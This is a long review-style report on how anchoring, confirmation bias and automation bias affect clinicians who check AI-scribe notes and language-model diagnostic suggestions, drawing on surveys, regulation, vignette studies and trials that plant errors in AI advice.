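# Cognitive biases in clinicians who review AI-drafted notes and diagnostic suggestions

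## What clinicians are asked to review, and the biases in question

Clinicians now spend part of their working day checking text that software has drafted, usually clinical notes or diagnostic suggestions. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician then edits and signs. Other software takes the details of a case and returns a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood. The clinician makes the final decision in both cases, so safety depends on how well they check the text. Research on clinical reasoning, and on how people work with automated systems, gives reasons to expect systematic errors in this checking.

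The practice spread fast. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed survey answers that 2,203 US hospitals gave between April and October 2025. After weighting, 73% of hospitals reported using ambient documentation (AI scribes), and 54% reported using AI for clinical decision support. The second category includes both older predictive models and language models, so the 54% doesn't show how many hospitals have software that writes differential diagnoses. A hospital also counts as a user no matter how few of its doctors use the tool.

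The shares are smaller among individual doctors. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in January and February, 28% of physicians reported using AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024, and 17% reported using it for assistive diagnosis, up from 12%. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) found that 14% of 1,003 UK general practitioners were using an AI scribe in August 2025 and another 39% meant to start soon. These doctors were volunteers from an online network, so they probably like technology more than most general practitioners do.

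### From speech to a signed note

In an invented case, a man of 52 sees his doctor about chest pain that began two days ago, after he carried boxes up to a loft. The doctor presses on the man's breastbone and finds it sore. While buttoning his shirt, the man mentions that his father had a heart attack at 46. The doctor says the pain could be muscular, but a heart tracing would be sensible.

An AI scribe turns that visit into a note in stages, which Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, sets out for clinicians:

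1. A microphone in a phone or laptop picks up the sound in the room, and the device converts it into numbers.
2. Speech recognition software turns the numbers into a transcript. Where the sound fits more than one wording, statistical patterns from earlier data help to settle the choice. Further processing groups the speech by speaker and labels each one as clinician, patient or relative.
3. A language model writes the draft note from the transcript and from instructions about format, predicting one likely continuation after another.
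4. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

Each stage after the recording works only from the output of the stage before it, so anything nobody says aloud is lost. For example, tenderness the doctor finds during the exam is missed unless the doctor mentions it. Kuhn warns that remarks made in side conversation may also be left out or given too little weight. This could happen to a family history the patient mentions while getting dressed. Speakers can also be mislabeled, so the doctor's question about arm pain may appear in the note as the patient's report of it.

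An AI-drafted note might give the assessment "musculoskeletal chest pain", include no family history, and still read fluently. Kuhn sees that fluency as part of the problem, since text that looks like a clinician's own work may discourage the scrutiny that would expose its errors. Biro, Pines and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* that the draft's layout, the prominence of its key elements and the steps for editing or accepting it all affect how well clinicians review it. They add that few vendors supply systematic evidence on how clinicians detect errors in their product. This criticism comes partly from within the industry, as one co-author is from Suki, a company that sells an AI scribe.

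### From case details to a differential diagnosis

In the diagnostic task, the clinician types or pastes in the facts of the case, or the software pulls them from the patient's record. A language model then returns a list of possible diagnoses, often with a line of reasoning for each. For the man with chest pain, the list might be muscle strain, inflamed rib cartilage, acid reflux and angina, in that order. The doctor can accept the order, move angina to the top, strike entries out, add one, or ignore the list. Depending on what the doctor decides, the patient gets a heart tracing and blood tests or goes home with painkillers.

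On the surface this is the same job as checking a note. The difference lies in what the reviewer can check against. The doctor who reviews the note was present at the encounter. Whether the man mentioned his father is a plain matter of fact, and the doctor heard the answer, so the check is a comparison between the draft and the doctor's memory. (Some systems keep the transcript or the recording, which would give a second thing to compare with.)

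Clinicians who leave the writing to a scribe may recall less about their patients, according to a brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The brief cites the generation effect, the finding that people retain information better when they produce it themselves than when they simply read it. AHRQ offers this as a concern, not as a measured effect of scribes. If the concern is correct, using a scribe weakens the memory that clinicians need to check its notes.

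A doctor reviewing a list of suggested diagnoses has to check it against the facts of the case and medical knowledge, because remembering the visit isn't enough to settle whether angina belongs first or fourth. The right answer may take days to emerge. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) contrasts this with breast screening, where software marks a region of an image and the radiologist checks the mark by looking at that region. A differential is a conclusion in fluent prose, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. Sánchez uses this point to explain why physicians with access to a language model did not diagnose measurably better in a trial where the model alone did well, but calls the explanation an untested hypothesis. It is plausible, because a doctor who could reliably tell a good list from a bad one would have little need for the list.

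One product can also combine the two tasks. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), includes the example of a scribe that adds "generated insights" to its summary, including possible diagnoses. An error in the summary could then lead to an error in the diagnostic reasoning. If the note omitted the father's heart attack and the model worked from the note, the model would rank the causes of chest pain without it, and a colleague who checked the list against the same note would find nothing wrong.

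### Why so much rests on the reviewer

Clinicians remain responsible for the notes they sign, including those drafted by a scribe, and Kuhn points out that errors in them can affect later treatment, billing and liability. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a July letter to hospital leaders, also makes users responsible for reviewing, validating and approving the output before anyone relies on it for patient care. The letter lists automation bias, a known weakness of this kind of review, among the risks that organisations should consider.

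British regulation now treats the two tasks differently. The MHRA guidance classifies software by the purpose its manufacturer intends. Software that suggests diagnoses is a medical device, even if it displays a disclaimer, while software that only drafts a summary or letter for a clinician to review is not. Previously, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* expected suppliers to hold at least the lowest class of device registration.

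The Royal College of Physicians objected to the change, arguing that these tools not only transcribe what people say but also identify, interpret and prioritise it. The chest pain case supports this view, because keeping the boxes in the summary and leaving out the father is a clinical judgement about what matters. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a related complaint from doctors and patient advocates that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess.

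In the United States, clinician review can keep even diagnostic software outside device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four legal criteria for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors. It must work with medical information about the patient or with sources such as studies and guidelines. It must support or give recommendations to a health professional. It must also be meant to let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation rather than rely primarily on the software.

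That last criterion concerns what the software is *intended* to make possible, which may differ from how a busy doctor uses it. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a legal commentary, the FDA also warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to over-rely on such software, especially when time is short. AHRQ calls the clinician the "final filter" in these arrangements and observes that they assume people review effectively and consistently, which people don't always do.

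### Faults in the text

Errors in a draft can be omissions or commissions. An omission is information that the encounter established but the draft leaves out, such as the father's heart attack. A commission is added or altered content that the encounter does not support. The doctor said that the pain *could* be muscular, but the draft gave a definite diagnosis of musculoskeletal pain, which is a commission by alteration. If the draft had included "denies breathlessness" when nobody asked about breathing, that would be a commission by addition. A draft that attributed the heart attack to the patient instead of his father would contain both an omission and a commission.

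Errors of commission and omission are both common enough to matter (in one simulated test that Kuhn cites, 70% of drafts had at least one error). A wrong statement is visible on the screen, but to notice an omission, the doctor has to remember the missing fact. This report uses "omission blindness" to mean accepting a text as sound when something is missing from it. Experiments are needed to show how often reviewers do this and whether they catch wrong statements more easily.

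Human-factors researchers, who study how people operate machines, use "omission error" and "commission error" for mistakes made by the operator. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no alert, and a commission error is acting on the machine's wrong advice. Sánchez reviews an example of each from breast imaging. In the omission example, ten screening readers in the UK's National Health Service looked at cancers that the AI had failed to flag. Their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39% with the AI and 71% without it. In the commission example, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Both studies were small, and both used far more machine errors than a clinic would see.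 In the rest of this report, omission and commission refer only to faults in a text.

### Biases in the reader

Anchoring means adjusting too little from an initial piece of information when later evidence points elsewhere. Our patient mentioned the boxes first, and the doctor suspected a muscular cause within the first minute. An anchored doctor would become only slightly less confident in that explanation after learning that the patient's father had a heart attack at 46, which should lower that confidence considerably. An AI draft can also create the anchor if "musculoskeletal" is the first word the reviewer sees.

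Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking, interpreting and weighing evidence so that it supports a hypothesis already held. A doctor who suspects that a patient's chest pain is muscular presses on the chest wall, counts soreness as support, and never asks whether climbing stairs brings the pain on. The AI draft then gives the same diagnosis. AHRQ expects clinicians to review output less thoroughly when it fits what they already suspect.

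Automation bias means following a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. Sánchez notes that researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in clinical decision support. For example, a doctor who would have put angina first may accept muscle strain because the software lists it first. AHRQ links the bias particularly to time pressure and heavy workload, the conditions that lead hospitals to buy these tools. It uses a separate term, automation complacency, for monitoring a system poorly, especially one that is usually right. Complacency is presumably a risk with AI-drafted notes, where a reviewer reads many correct lines in a row.

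These biases are harder to tell apart in a clinic than on paper. A signed note that contains "musculoskeletal" but omits the father's early heart attack could result from any of the three. It could equally result from a doctor forgetting the remark about the father, or not knowing how much a parent's early heart attack raises the risk. The finished record won't show which of these was the cause. Gaps in knowledge deserve more attention than they usually get, since Sánchez cites evidence that they contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do.

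Researchers mostly study these biases under controlled conditions. Many use vignettes, which are written patient cases for testing diagnostic reasoning. These researchers try to distinguish anchoring from confirmation bias by varying what the clinician learns first or by tracking which facts the clinician looks for next. Others plant a known error in a draft or suggestion to see whether reviewers catch it. The catch rate is the share of errors in a draft that the reviewer corrects.

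Doctors can make two kinds of error with diagnostic suggestions. Suppose the man does have angina. A doctor who accepts a list headed by muscle strain shows over-reliance, which means accepting wrong machine advice. If the list had put angina first and the doctor had dismissed it, that would be under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. In a study that measures only over-reliance, a doctor who rejects every suggestion would get a perfect score.

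## Anchoring and confirmation bias in diagnosis without AI

Researchers studied how doctors reach a diagnosis long before software could draft one. Their work is relevant to AI drafts because doctors have always read what others have written about a patient, such as a referral letter or triage note, before forming a view. The evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests, partly because anchoring and confirmation bias often lead to the same wrong diagnosis.

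### Early hypotheses and later tests

In the usual hypothetico-deductive account of diagnosis, doctors form a few hypotheses early in the visit, before they have all the facts, and use them to decide what to ask, examine and test. Each result makes some hypotheses more likely and others less likely, and the cycle repeats until one is good enough to act on. *Artificial Intelligent Agent Architecture and Clinical Decision-Making in the Healthcare Sector* (Huang, Choudhary and Kuo, 2024) divides the process into four steps: collecting data, generating hypotheses, testing them, and reflecting on the outcome.

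In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, Martínez and Martínez (2026) separate the two biases by when they affect diagnosis. Anchoring occurs at the start, sometimes before doctors have any hypothesis, whereas confirmation bias distorts how they test a hypothesis they have already formed.

Looking for confirming evidence can work well when that evidence is strong. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026), in *Clarifying the muddle*, describe a rule for deciding whether a patient with a suspected heart attack should go to a coronary care unit. The doctor first checks the heart tracing for a particular abnormality and sends the patient to the unit if it is present. Otherwise the doctor considers chest pain, and then a question that covers five other predictors. Every step seeks confirmation, and the rule works because the abnormality on the tracing is such strong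 evidence. A sore breastbone is much weaker evidence that chest pain is harmless, so seeking confirmation would work badly there.

### A worked example

Take the man with chest pain again, and suppose his doctor puts the chance of a muscular cause at 60%. She could ask whether climbing stairs brings the pain on. Suppose also that a "yes" is four times likelier if the pain is *not* muscular. (Both numbers are invented.)

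Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 60% means odds of 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. The "yes" divides the odds by four, which gives 0.375, or a probability of 27%. A doctor who updates fully now thinks a muscular cause is fairly unlikely.

Another doctor hears the same answer but anchors on her first estimate, moving only half the distance in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which each finding adds or subtracts a fixed amount). She divides the odds by two instead of four, so they fall to 0.75 and the probability falls to 43%. A doctor who never asks about stairs stays at 60%. This is confirmation bias if she doesn't ask because she is looking only for evidence that supports her diagnosis.

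Confirmation bias can also produce the 43%. A doctor might ask about stairs, hear "yes", and give the answer half its proper weight because it doesn't fit her theory. To distinguish her from the anchored doctor, we need a finding that points the other way. Suppose twisting his trunk also hurts, and that this is four times as likely if the pain *is* muscular.

| How the doctor treats the evidence | Chance of muscular pain after the stairs question | After the twisting question |
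|---|---|---|
| Gives both answers full weight | 27% | 60% |
| Gives both answers half weight (anchoring) | 43% | 60% |
| Gives half weight only to the unwelcome answer (confirmation bias) | 43% | 75% |
| Never asks about stairs (confirmation bias) | 60% | 86% |

The anchored doctor reaches the correct figure only because two equal shortfalls cancel out. The two doctors with confirmation bias move further towards their initial diagnosis.

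Published definitions don't always make this distinction. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* uses the term "anchoring" when a doctor undervalues information that doesn't support the first impression, the case in the third row of the table.

### What vignette studies can separate

In a typical vignette study, doctors read a case with an early cue that points to one diagnosis, followed by evidence against it. The researchers then count how many keep the diagnosis the cue suggested. Martínez and Martínez argue that researchers can't tell from this count which bias is responsible.

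Martínez and Martínez's main example is a 2025 Spanish experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues, in which the patient in the vignette suggests a serious diagnosis. The suggestion influenced the physicians' decisions (regression coefficient 1.396, *p* = 0.016), which the Spanish team attributed to anchoring. Martínez and Martínez accept the effect but dispute that it is anchoring. In the classic anchoring experiments, even random numbers shifted people's estimates, whereas a patient who names a disease gives the physician a hypothesis to test. The Spanish team also didn't record what physicians suspected before they read the suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether it changed an existing judgement or started a one-sided search for evidence.

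Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment with four groups and a control group that sees no cue. Two groups would see a cue with no medical meaning, such as the patient's number in the queue, and two would see a cue that suggests a disease. In each pair, one group would write down its hypotheses before seeing the cue and the other afterwards. Any shift caused by the queue number would be due to anchoring alone. The groups given a disease cue would show whether it affects doctors differently once they have committed to their own hypotheses.

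This is an opinion paper with no data. The queue number in its proposed test seems unlikely to move a doctor from angina to muscle strain. If it didn't, the result would show little about a more realistic anchor, such as a draft note that opens with "musculoskeletal".

Their suggestions for tracing the process look more useful. In an interactive vignette, doctors have to request each part of the history and each test, so researchers can see what they look for and in what order. A doctor who keeps ordering tests that could support the suggested disease, and none that could rule out the alternatives, is showing confirmation bias. Researchers can't see this pattern if the vignette gives all the facts at the start. They can also ask participants to think aloud. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* used this method in simulations and linked confirmation bias with long,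 narrow evaluation of a single hypothesis. However, participants may not say everything they think, and researchers still have to judge which bias a remark reveals.

### Why estimates of anchoring vary so much

The best-known figures come from *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016), a systematic review of 20 studies with 6,810 physicians. The reviewers rated most of the studies low in quality. Across the studies that covered the most biases, the figure for anchoring ranged from 5.9% to 87.8%. Huang and colleagues repeat this range as the prevalence of anchoring among physicians, but the studies with the lowest and highest figures measured different things.

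The low figure matches Crowley, Legowski and colleagues (2012), in *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*. In the study, 71 pathologists, from first-year residents to specialists in their second year of practice, diagnosed a total of 2,230 skin disease cases from digital slides. They logged their findings, hypotheses and diagnoses in software that used a fixed rule to detect each bias. Anchoring meant entering a hypothesis, then findings, then a diagnosis that those findings didn't support, and not correcting the diagnosis later. Confirmation bias meant entering a wrong diagnosis and then a finding that supported it.

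The software detected anchoring bias in 5.9% of cases for the median participant. The share of physicians who ever anchor could be far higher. Anchoring worked well about as often as it failed, since in another 5.3% of cases the median participant started from an early hypothesis and reached a diagnosis that the findings supported.

The median for confirmation bias was zero. Crowley and colleagues usefully gave the two biases separate rules, but this result may reflect the rule more than the pathologists' behavior. The rule required a pathologist to log a supporting finding after the wrong diagnosis, and pathologists were instructed not to enter steps they hadn't used. The software therefore couldn't detect a pathologist who scanned the slide for support without logging anything.

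*Seen Through Their Eyes* (Ogdie, Reilly and colleagues, 2012) is at the other end of the range. Forty-one internal medicine residents wrote about diagnostic errors and discussed them in small groups, as part of a teaching exercise on the subject. The review records anchoring in 88% of cases, availability bias (judging a diagnosis likely because it comes to mind easily) in 76%, and framing effects in 56%. All of these cases had already gone wrong, and many evidently received several labels. The figures can't show how often residents anchor in ordinary work, because nobody examined the cases where a first impression turned out to be right.

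Other studies have the same problem. *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan* (Watari, Tokuda and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 130 physicians about their most memorable diagnostic errors. In *Analysis of diagnostic error cases among Japanese residents*, residents heard a short lecture on cognitive biases and then looked for them in their own errors. People who have just learned about these biases, and who know the diagnosis was wrong, will probably identify at least one in the case.

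Outcomes can also affect how doctors judge other doctors' work. In one study in the Saposnik review, emergency physicians who were given six cases rated care more generously when the patient did well. Martínez and Martínez cite a 2017 vignette study by Zwaan and colleagues in which even experts in diagnostic error frequently disagreed about which biases a case contained.

The range of 5.9% to 87.8% mostly reflects differences in what researchers counted and which cases they chose. Averaging the two figures would be meaningless, and neither predicts how often a doctor would anchor on an AI draft.

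### A few words in the triage record

A more informative method is to compare similar patients whose records differ in what the doctor reads first. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) made this comparison in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, using emergency visits to US Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018. Of these studies, theirs most resembles reviewing a draft, because the physicians began with a short text someone else had written.

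Every patient in the study had congestive heart failure and arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs. Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse filled in the "Patient Visit Reason" field. Some entries gave only the symptom, while others also named heart failure, for example as "SOB/CHF". Heart failure was already in every patient's history, so naming it in the entry mainly made it more prominent.

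Of 108,019 visits, 4.1% had an entry mentioning heart failure. Ly and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses, several risk factors for embolism and the severity of the heart failure, and compared visits handled by the same physician.

| Outcome, after adjustment | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Physician tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
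| Physician ordered BNP, a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Physicians tested for embolism about a third less often when the entry mentioned heart failure. Yet the 30-day rates of embolism were similar, which suggests that these patients were no less likely to have a clot. Ly and colleagues conclude that mentioning heart failure contributed to later testing and delayed diagnosis.

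The evidence for a difference in testing between the groups is strong (95% confidence interval, 3.5 to 5.7 percentage points), but the evidence on delay is weaker. About 4,400 visits had the heart failure label, and before adjustment 0.05% of them, or roughly two patients, led to a diagnosis of embolism in the department. The other group's rate would have produced about eleven. The confidence interval for the 30-day difference runs from 0.23 points lower to 0.36 points higher, which is wide when the rate is close to 1%. The comparison also relies on the assumption that a missed clot keeps causing symptoms until someone finds it.

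The nurses also didn't assign the labels at random. Patients whose entry mentioned heart failure tended to have had it longer, with more hospital admissions for it, and they had fewer recorded risk factors for embolism. Adjustment can't account for factors missing from the records, such as swollen legs or a nurse's knowledge that this patient comes in with the same problem every few months. Patients may also have told both the nurse and the physician that their heart failure was getting worse. In that case the physician would be responding to the patient, and the written entry would only reflect what the patient said. Ly and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude this.

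The study's title attributes the effect to anchoring, but the pattern of tests fits confirmation bias at least as well. Physicians ordered more of the test that could support a diagnosis of heart failure and fewer of the tests that could reveal the alternative, an imbalance that Martínez and Martínez would treat as a sign of confirmation bias. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* (2023), a reply to two critics, Ly and Song agreed that earlier anchoring research had focused on numbers and that controlled experiments would help.

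In a study by Bytzer that the Saposnik review includes, specialists assessed five endoscopy cases, two of which had identical videos. Only 23% of the specialists gave those two cases the same diagnosis. Differences between the patients can't explain this, since the images were the same, and the review attributes it to the prior information the specialists had. *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making* reports a related effect in breast imaging, where radiologists can overlook cancers when they have earlier diagnostic information.

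Together with the triage study, these results make it plausible that a diagnosis in an AI draft would influence the doctor who reads it. They can't show how strong that influence would be, because doctors may trust software more or less than they trust a nurse or a colleague.

### Bias or missing knowledge

Researchers also disagree about how much diagnostic error comes from bias. Scott (2009), in *Errors in clinical reasoning*, states the common view that most reasoning errors occur because human thinking is fallible under complexity, uncertainty and time pressure, rather than because of incompetence or inadequate knowledge. Norman and Eva (2010), in *Diagnostic error and clinical reasoning*, described a consensus in the literature that most errors are cognitive and result from one or more biases. The view is still current. Amoretti and Lalumera write that cognitive errors typically come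 from misapplying medical knowledge rather than lacking it.

Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, accept that experimenters can induce biases, particularly availability bias, but say that nobody has firmly established how much these biases contribute to real diagnostic errors. They also question the popular idea that fast, intuitive thinking causes errors and slow, analytical thinking corrects them, because both can go wrong. In their reading of the evidence, teaching doctors to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits.

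*Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) takes Norman and colleagues to mean that knowledge deficits are the primary cause of diagnostic error, and argues that there is substantial evidence against this view. It adds that the question is hard to settle because clinical reasoning is fast, doctors rarely write it down, and they may not be aware of all of it.

The usual statistics don't show how often bias causes diagnostic errors. Amoretti and Lalumera cite an estimate that cognitive factors alone account for up to 28% of diagnostic errors, and note that it rests on older studies. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 75% of errors in internal medicine are cognitive in origin. Both could be right if the larger figure includes errors to which the organisation of care also contributed. But "cognitive" is a broad category that includes errors made because a doctor never learned a fact, which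 need not involve bias.

If warning doctors about biases doesn't help, the biases might be unimportant, or they might just be hard to overcome, so the argument from teaching is weaker than it appears. Amoretti and Lalumera note that researchers usually describe cognitive biases as persistent, even in people who know about them. Similarly, a small benefit from better-organised knowledge shows that knowledge matters, but not what share of errors it explains.

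In the chest pain example, the two explanations can lead to the same estimate. The anchored doctor reached 43% because she gave the answer about stairs half its weight in log-odds. An unbiased doctor who wrongly believed that the answer was only twice as likely with non-muscular pain as with muscular pain would also reach 43%. A doctor who didn't know that pain on exertion suggests angina might never ask about stairs, and would stay at 60%. To separate these cases, researchers would have to ask doctors, away from the patient, how much they think each finding should count.

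Crowley and colleagues tried to deal with this by giving participants 20 minutes to study each group of diseases before they started on the slides. The software then detected at least one bias in 51.2% of the cases with a wrong diagnosis. This is weaker evidence that bias caused the errors than it seems, because most of the rules could only detect a bias when the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, which built in some of the association between bias and error. Participants also got about two thirds of the diagnoses wrong even after studying, which suggests that many still didn't know enough.

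Anchoring and confirmation bias weren't the main biases in that study, either. The software detected anchoring in 10.7% of the wrong diagnoses and confirmation bias in 0.7%. It detected search satisficing, which means stopping as soon as something seems to fit, in 33.5%.

Bias and gaps in knowledge probably both matter, but no study here credibly estimates how much each contributes. Their relative contributions affect which remedies are worth trying, since a reminder to reflect or a checklist of alternatives is of limited help to a doctor who doesn't know what the findings mean. Experiments on AI advice can avoid part of this problem by randomly assigning doctors to see a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none. Knowledge should then be about equal across the groups, so differences in their diagnoses can be attributed to the suggestion.

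## Trials that put errors into diagnostic suggestions

Ly and colleagues could only adjust for differences between their two groups of patients. Researchers who plant errors in diagnostic suggestions avoid this problem by deciding at random which doctors see the errors. They also write the errors themselves, so they know the right answer from the start.

### Forty-four physicians in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of this kind, which Qazi and colleagues ran between June and August 2025. They recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, in person or over video, and together they completed 264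 cases.

Every physician could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, alongside ordinary diagnostic resources. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The cases came in random order so that no pattern would reveal the errors.

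The team wanted errors that were subtle and clinically significant but that trained doctors should be able to identify, according to *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's public record. For the man with chest pain, such an error might be a recommendation that ranks muscle strain first and cites his sore breastbone as conclusive evidence.

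Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The team's preregistered plan, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the marking scheme. Participants name three possible diagnoses and earn a point for each plausible one. They earn up to two points for correct findings that support a diagnosis and up to two for findings that count against it. Their top diagnosis earns up to two points, as does each of up to three next steps. The total is expressed as a percentage.

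The main score covers a whole chain of reasoning, so a physician who adopts a flawed recommendation can lose points on several items. The secondary outcome, accuracy of the top diagnosis alone, is narrower and easier to interpret.

| Outcome, averaged over all six cases | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
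| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The gap in the main score was 11.6 points before statistical adjustment and 14.0 after. Both exceed the 8-point gap the team designed the trial to detect. Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7), as would happen if the errors ruined some answers and did not affect others.

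### Wrong advice, right advice and no advice

Both groups in this trial had access to a model, so the result measures how much worse physicians do when some of the advice is wrong than when all of it is sound. It doesn't show whether the physicians with flawed advice would have done better without AI.

The trial's results don't show whether physicians given the planted errors did better or worse than they would have done alone. That group scored 73.3% on the six cases. If physicians working alone would have scored 65%, the group still benefited from the model. If they would have scored 80%, the flawed advice lowered scores by nearly 7 points and the sound advice raised them by about 5.

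Sánchez describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex vignettes. Those without a language model had a median score of 74%, almost exactly what the Pakistani physicians scored when half their advice contained errors. The two trials tested different doctors on different cases, so the 74% is a poor baseline for the Pakistani trial.

Other studies did include an unaided condition, and clinicians in them did worse with wrong advice than with none. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on a 2023 study in which Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians predictions from a systematically biased AI model. Accuracy fell below the clinicians' own baseline, to 61.7% when the predictions came without explanations and 63.9% when they came with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jabbour's team concluded that clinicians may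 not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI. The British screening readers mentioned earlier also did worse with the software on the cancers it had missed.

The Pakistani trial's averages also include three cases, half the total, in which both groups saw sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the loss on a case with a planted error would be about 28 points in the main score and 37 points in top-choice accuracy, twice the published differences.

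That doubling assumes the planted errors didn't affect scores on the clean cases, but they could have raised or lowered them. A physician who catches an error in the second case may distrust good advice in the third and score lower there. Some of the difference would then come from the clean cases, and the planted errors would have lowered scores on the cases that contained them by less than 28 points. But catching an error could also make her read everything more carefully and do better on the clean cases, which would put the effect above 28 points.

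Physicians who never consulted ChatGPT also dilute the measured effect. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted it. If the flawed advice had no effect on the other 30%, the average loss among those who did consult it was closer to 20 points than 14 (14 divided by 0.7). This estimate is rough, since physicians who choose to consult a model may differ from those who don't. The published figure is best read as the effect of offering flawed advice to doctors who are free to ignore it, which is also the situation in most clinics.

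The advice in the comparison group may also have contained errors. The researchers describe it as error-free, but in their registered plan they said only that it would contain no deliberate errors. Any mistakes ChatGPT-4o made on its own would have lowered that group's scores and narrowed the gap.

The 20 hours of training evidently didn't make these physicians immune to automation bias. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so its results can't establish whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or much worse. Members of the same team have since run a randomised trial of behavioural nudges to reduce the bias, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

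### Errors the model made by itself

Planted errors are artificial and may not do the same damage as a model's own mistakes. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, studied models' own mistakes using real admission records from patients with rare blood diseases at a large hospital in Chengdu, China. They removed the diagnoses and asked seven language models for the ten most likely conditions. The best model, ChatGPT-o1-preview, included the right disease in 70.3% of 158 cases. In the other 30% or so, the correct diagnosis was missing from the list a doctor would have seen.

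Twenty-eight physicians each diagnosed five cases in three steps. They gave a first diagnosis after reading the record, a second after seeing ChatGPT-o1's list of ten possible diagnoses, and a third after seeing the model's reasoning. They couldn't return to an earlier step, so the first answer shows what each physician thought before the model could influence them.

Overall, physicians' diagnoses improved after they saw the list. Yu and colleagues call the model's output "biased" when the list lacked the correct diagnosis, and in those cases physicians' second answers mostly failed to improve or got worse. The odds of that outcome were about 46 times higher than when the list contained the diagnosis, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 5,868, which is too wide to show much more than that the odds were several times higher. Intervals this wide tend to occur when one outcome is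 very rare in one of the groups. Here, presumably, almost no physician reached the correct diagnosis after reading a list that omitted it.

A list can only prompt a doctor to think of a rare disease if the disease is on it, so much of this result reflects the absence of a benefit. Yu and colleagues also grouped unchanged answers with answers that got worse, and only the worse answers show that the model did harm. The paper is good evidence that physicians' gains depend on the model being right, but it is weaker evidence of over-reliance than the odds ratio suggests.

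The physicians rated the output much lower when the list had missed the diagnosis. They gave the ratings after the researchers had revealed the true answer, so the low scores don't show that the physicians had noticed the error themselves.

### Tracing the study of 223 health professionals

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describe a simulated study of 223 health professionals. According to the review, correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, and incorrect support lowered accuracy significantly below baseline.

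In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), physicians and nurses judged from photographs whether the skin at the edge of wounds was macerated, meaning softened by too much moisture. They did this first alone and then with recommendations from image-recognition software, some of which were incorrect. The task involved no differential diagnosis and no written argument to evaluate, so it differs considerably from reviewing a language model's reasoning.

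The tenfold figure is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that clinicians were correct ten times as often. If clinicians judged 40% of wounds correctly when the advice was wrong, their odds of being correct would be 0.67. Multiplying those odds by ten gives 6.7, which corresponds to 87% correct, or roughly double the accuracy. The confusion didn't start with the review, because Kücking and colleagues themselves wrote that participants were "ten times more likely" to be correct.

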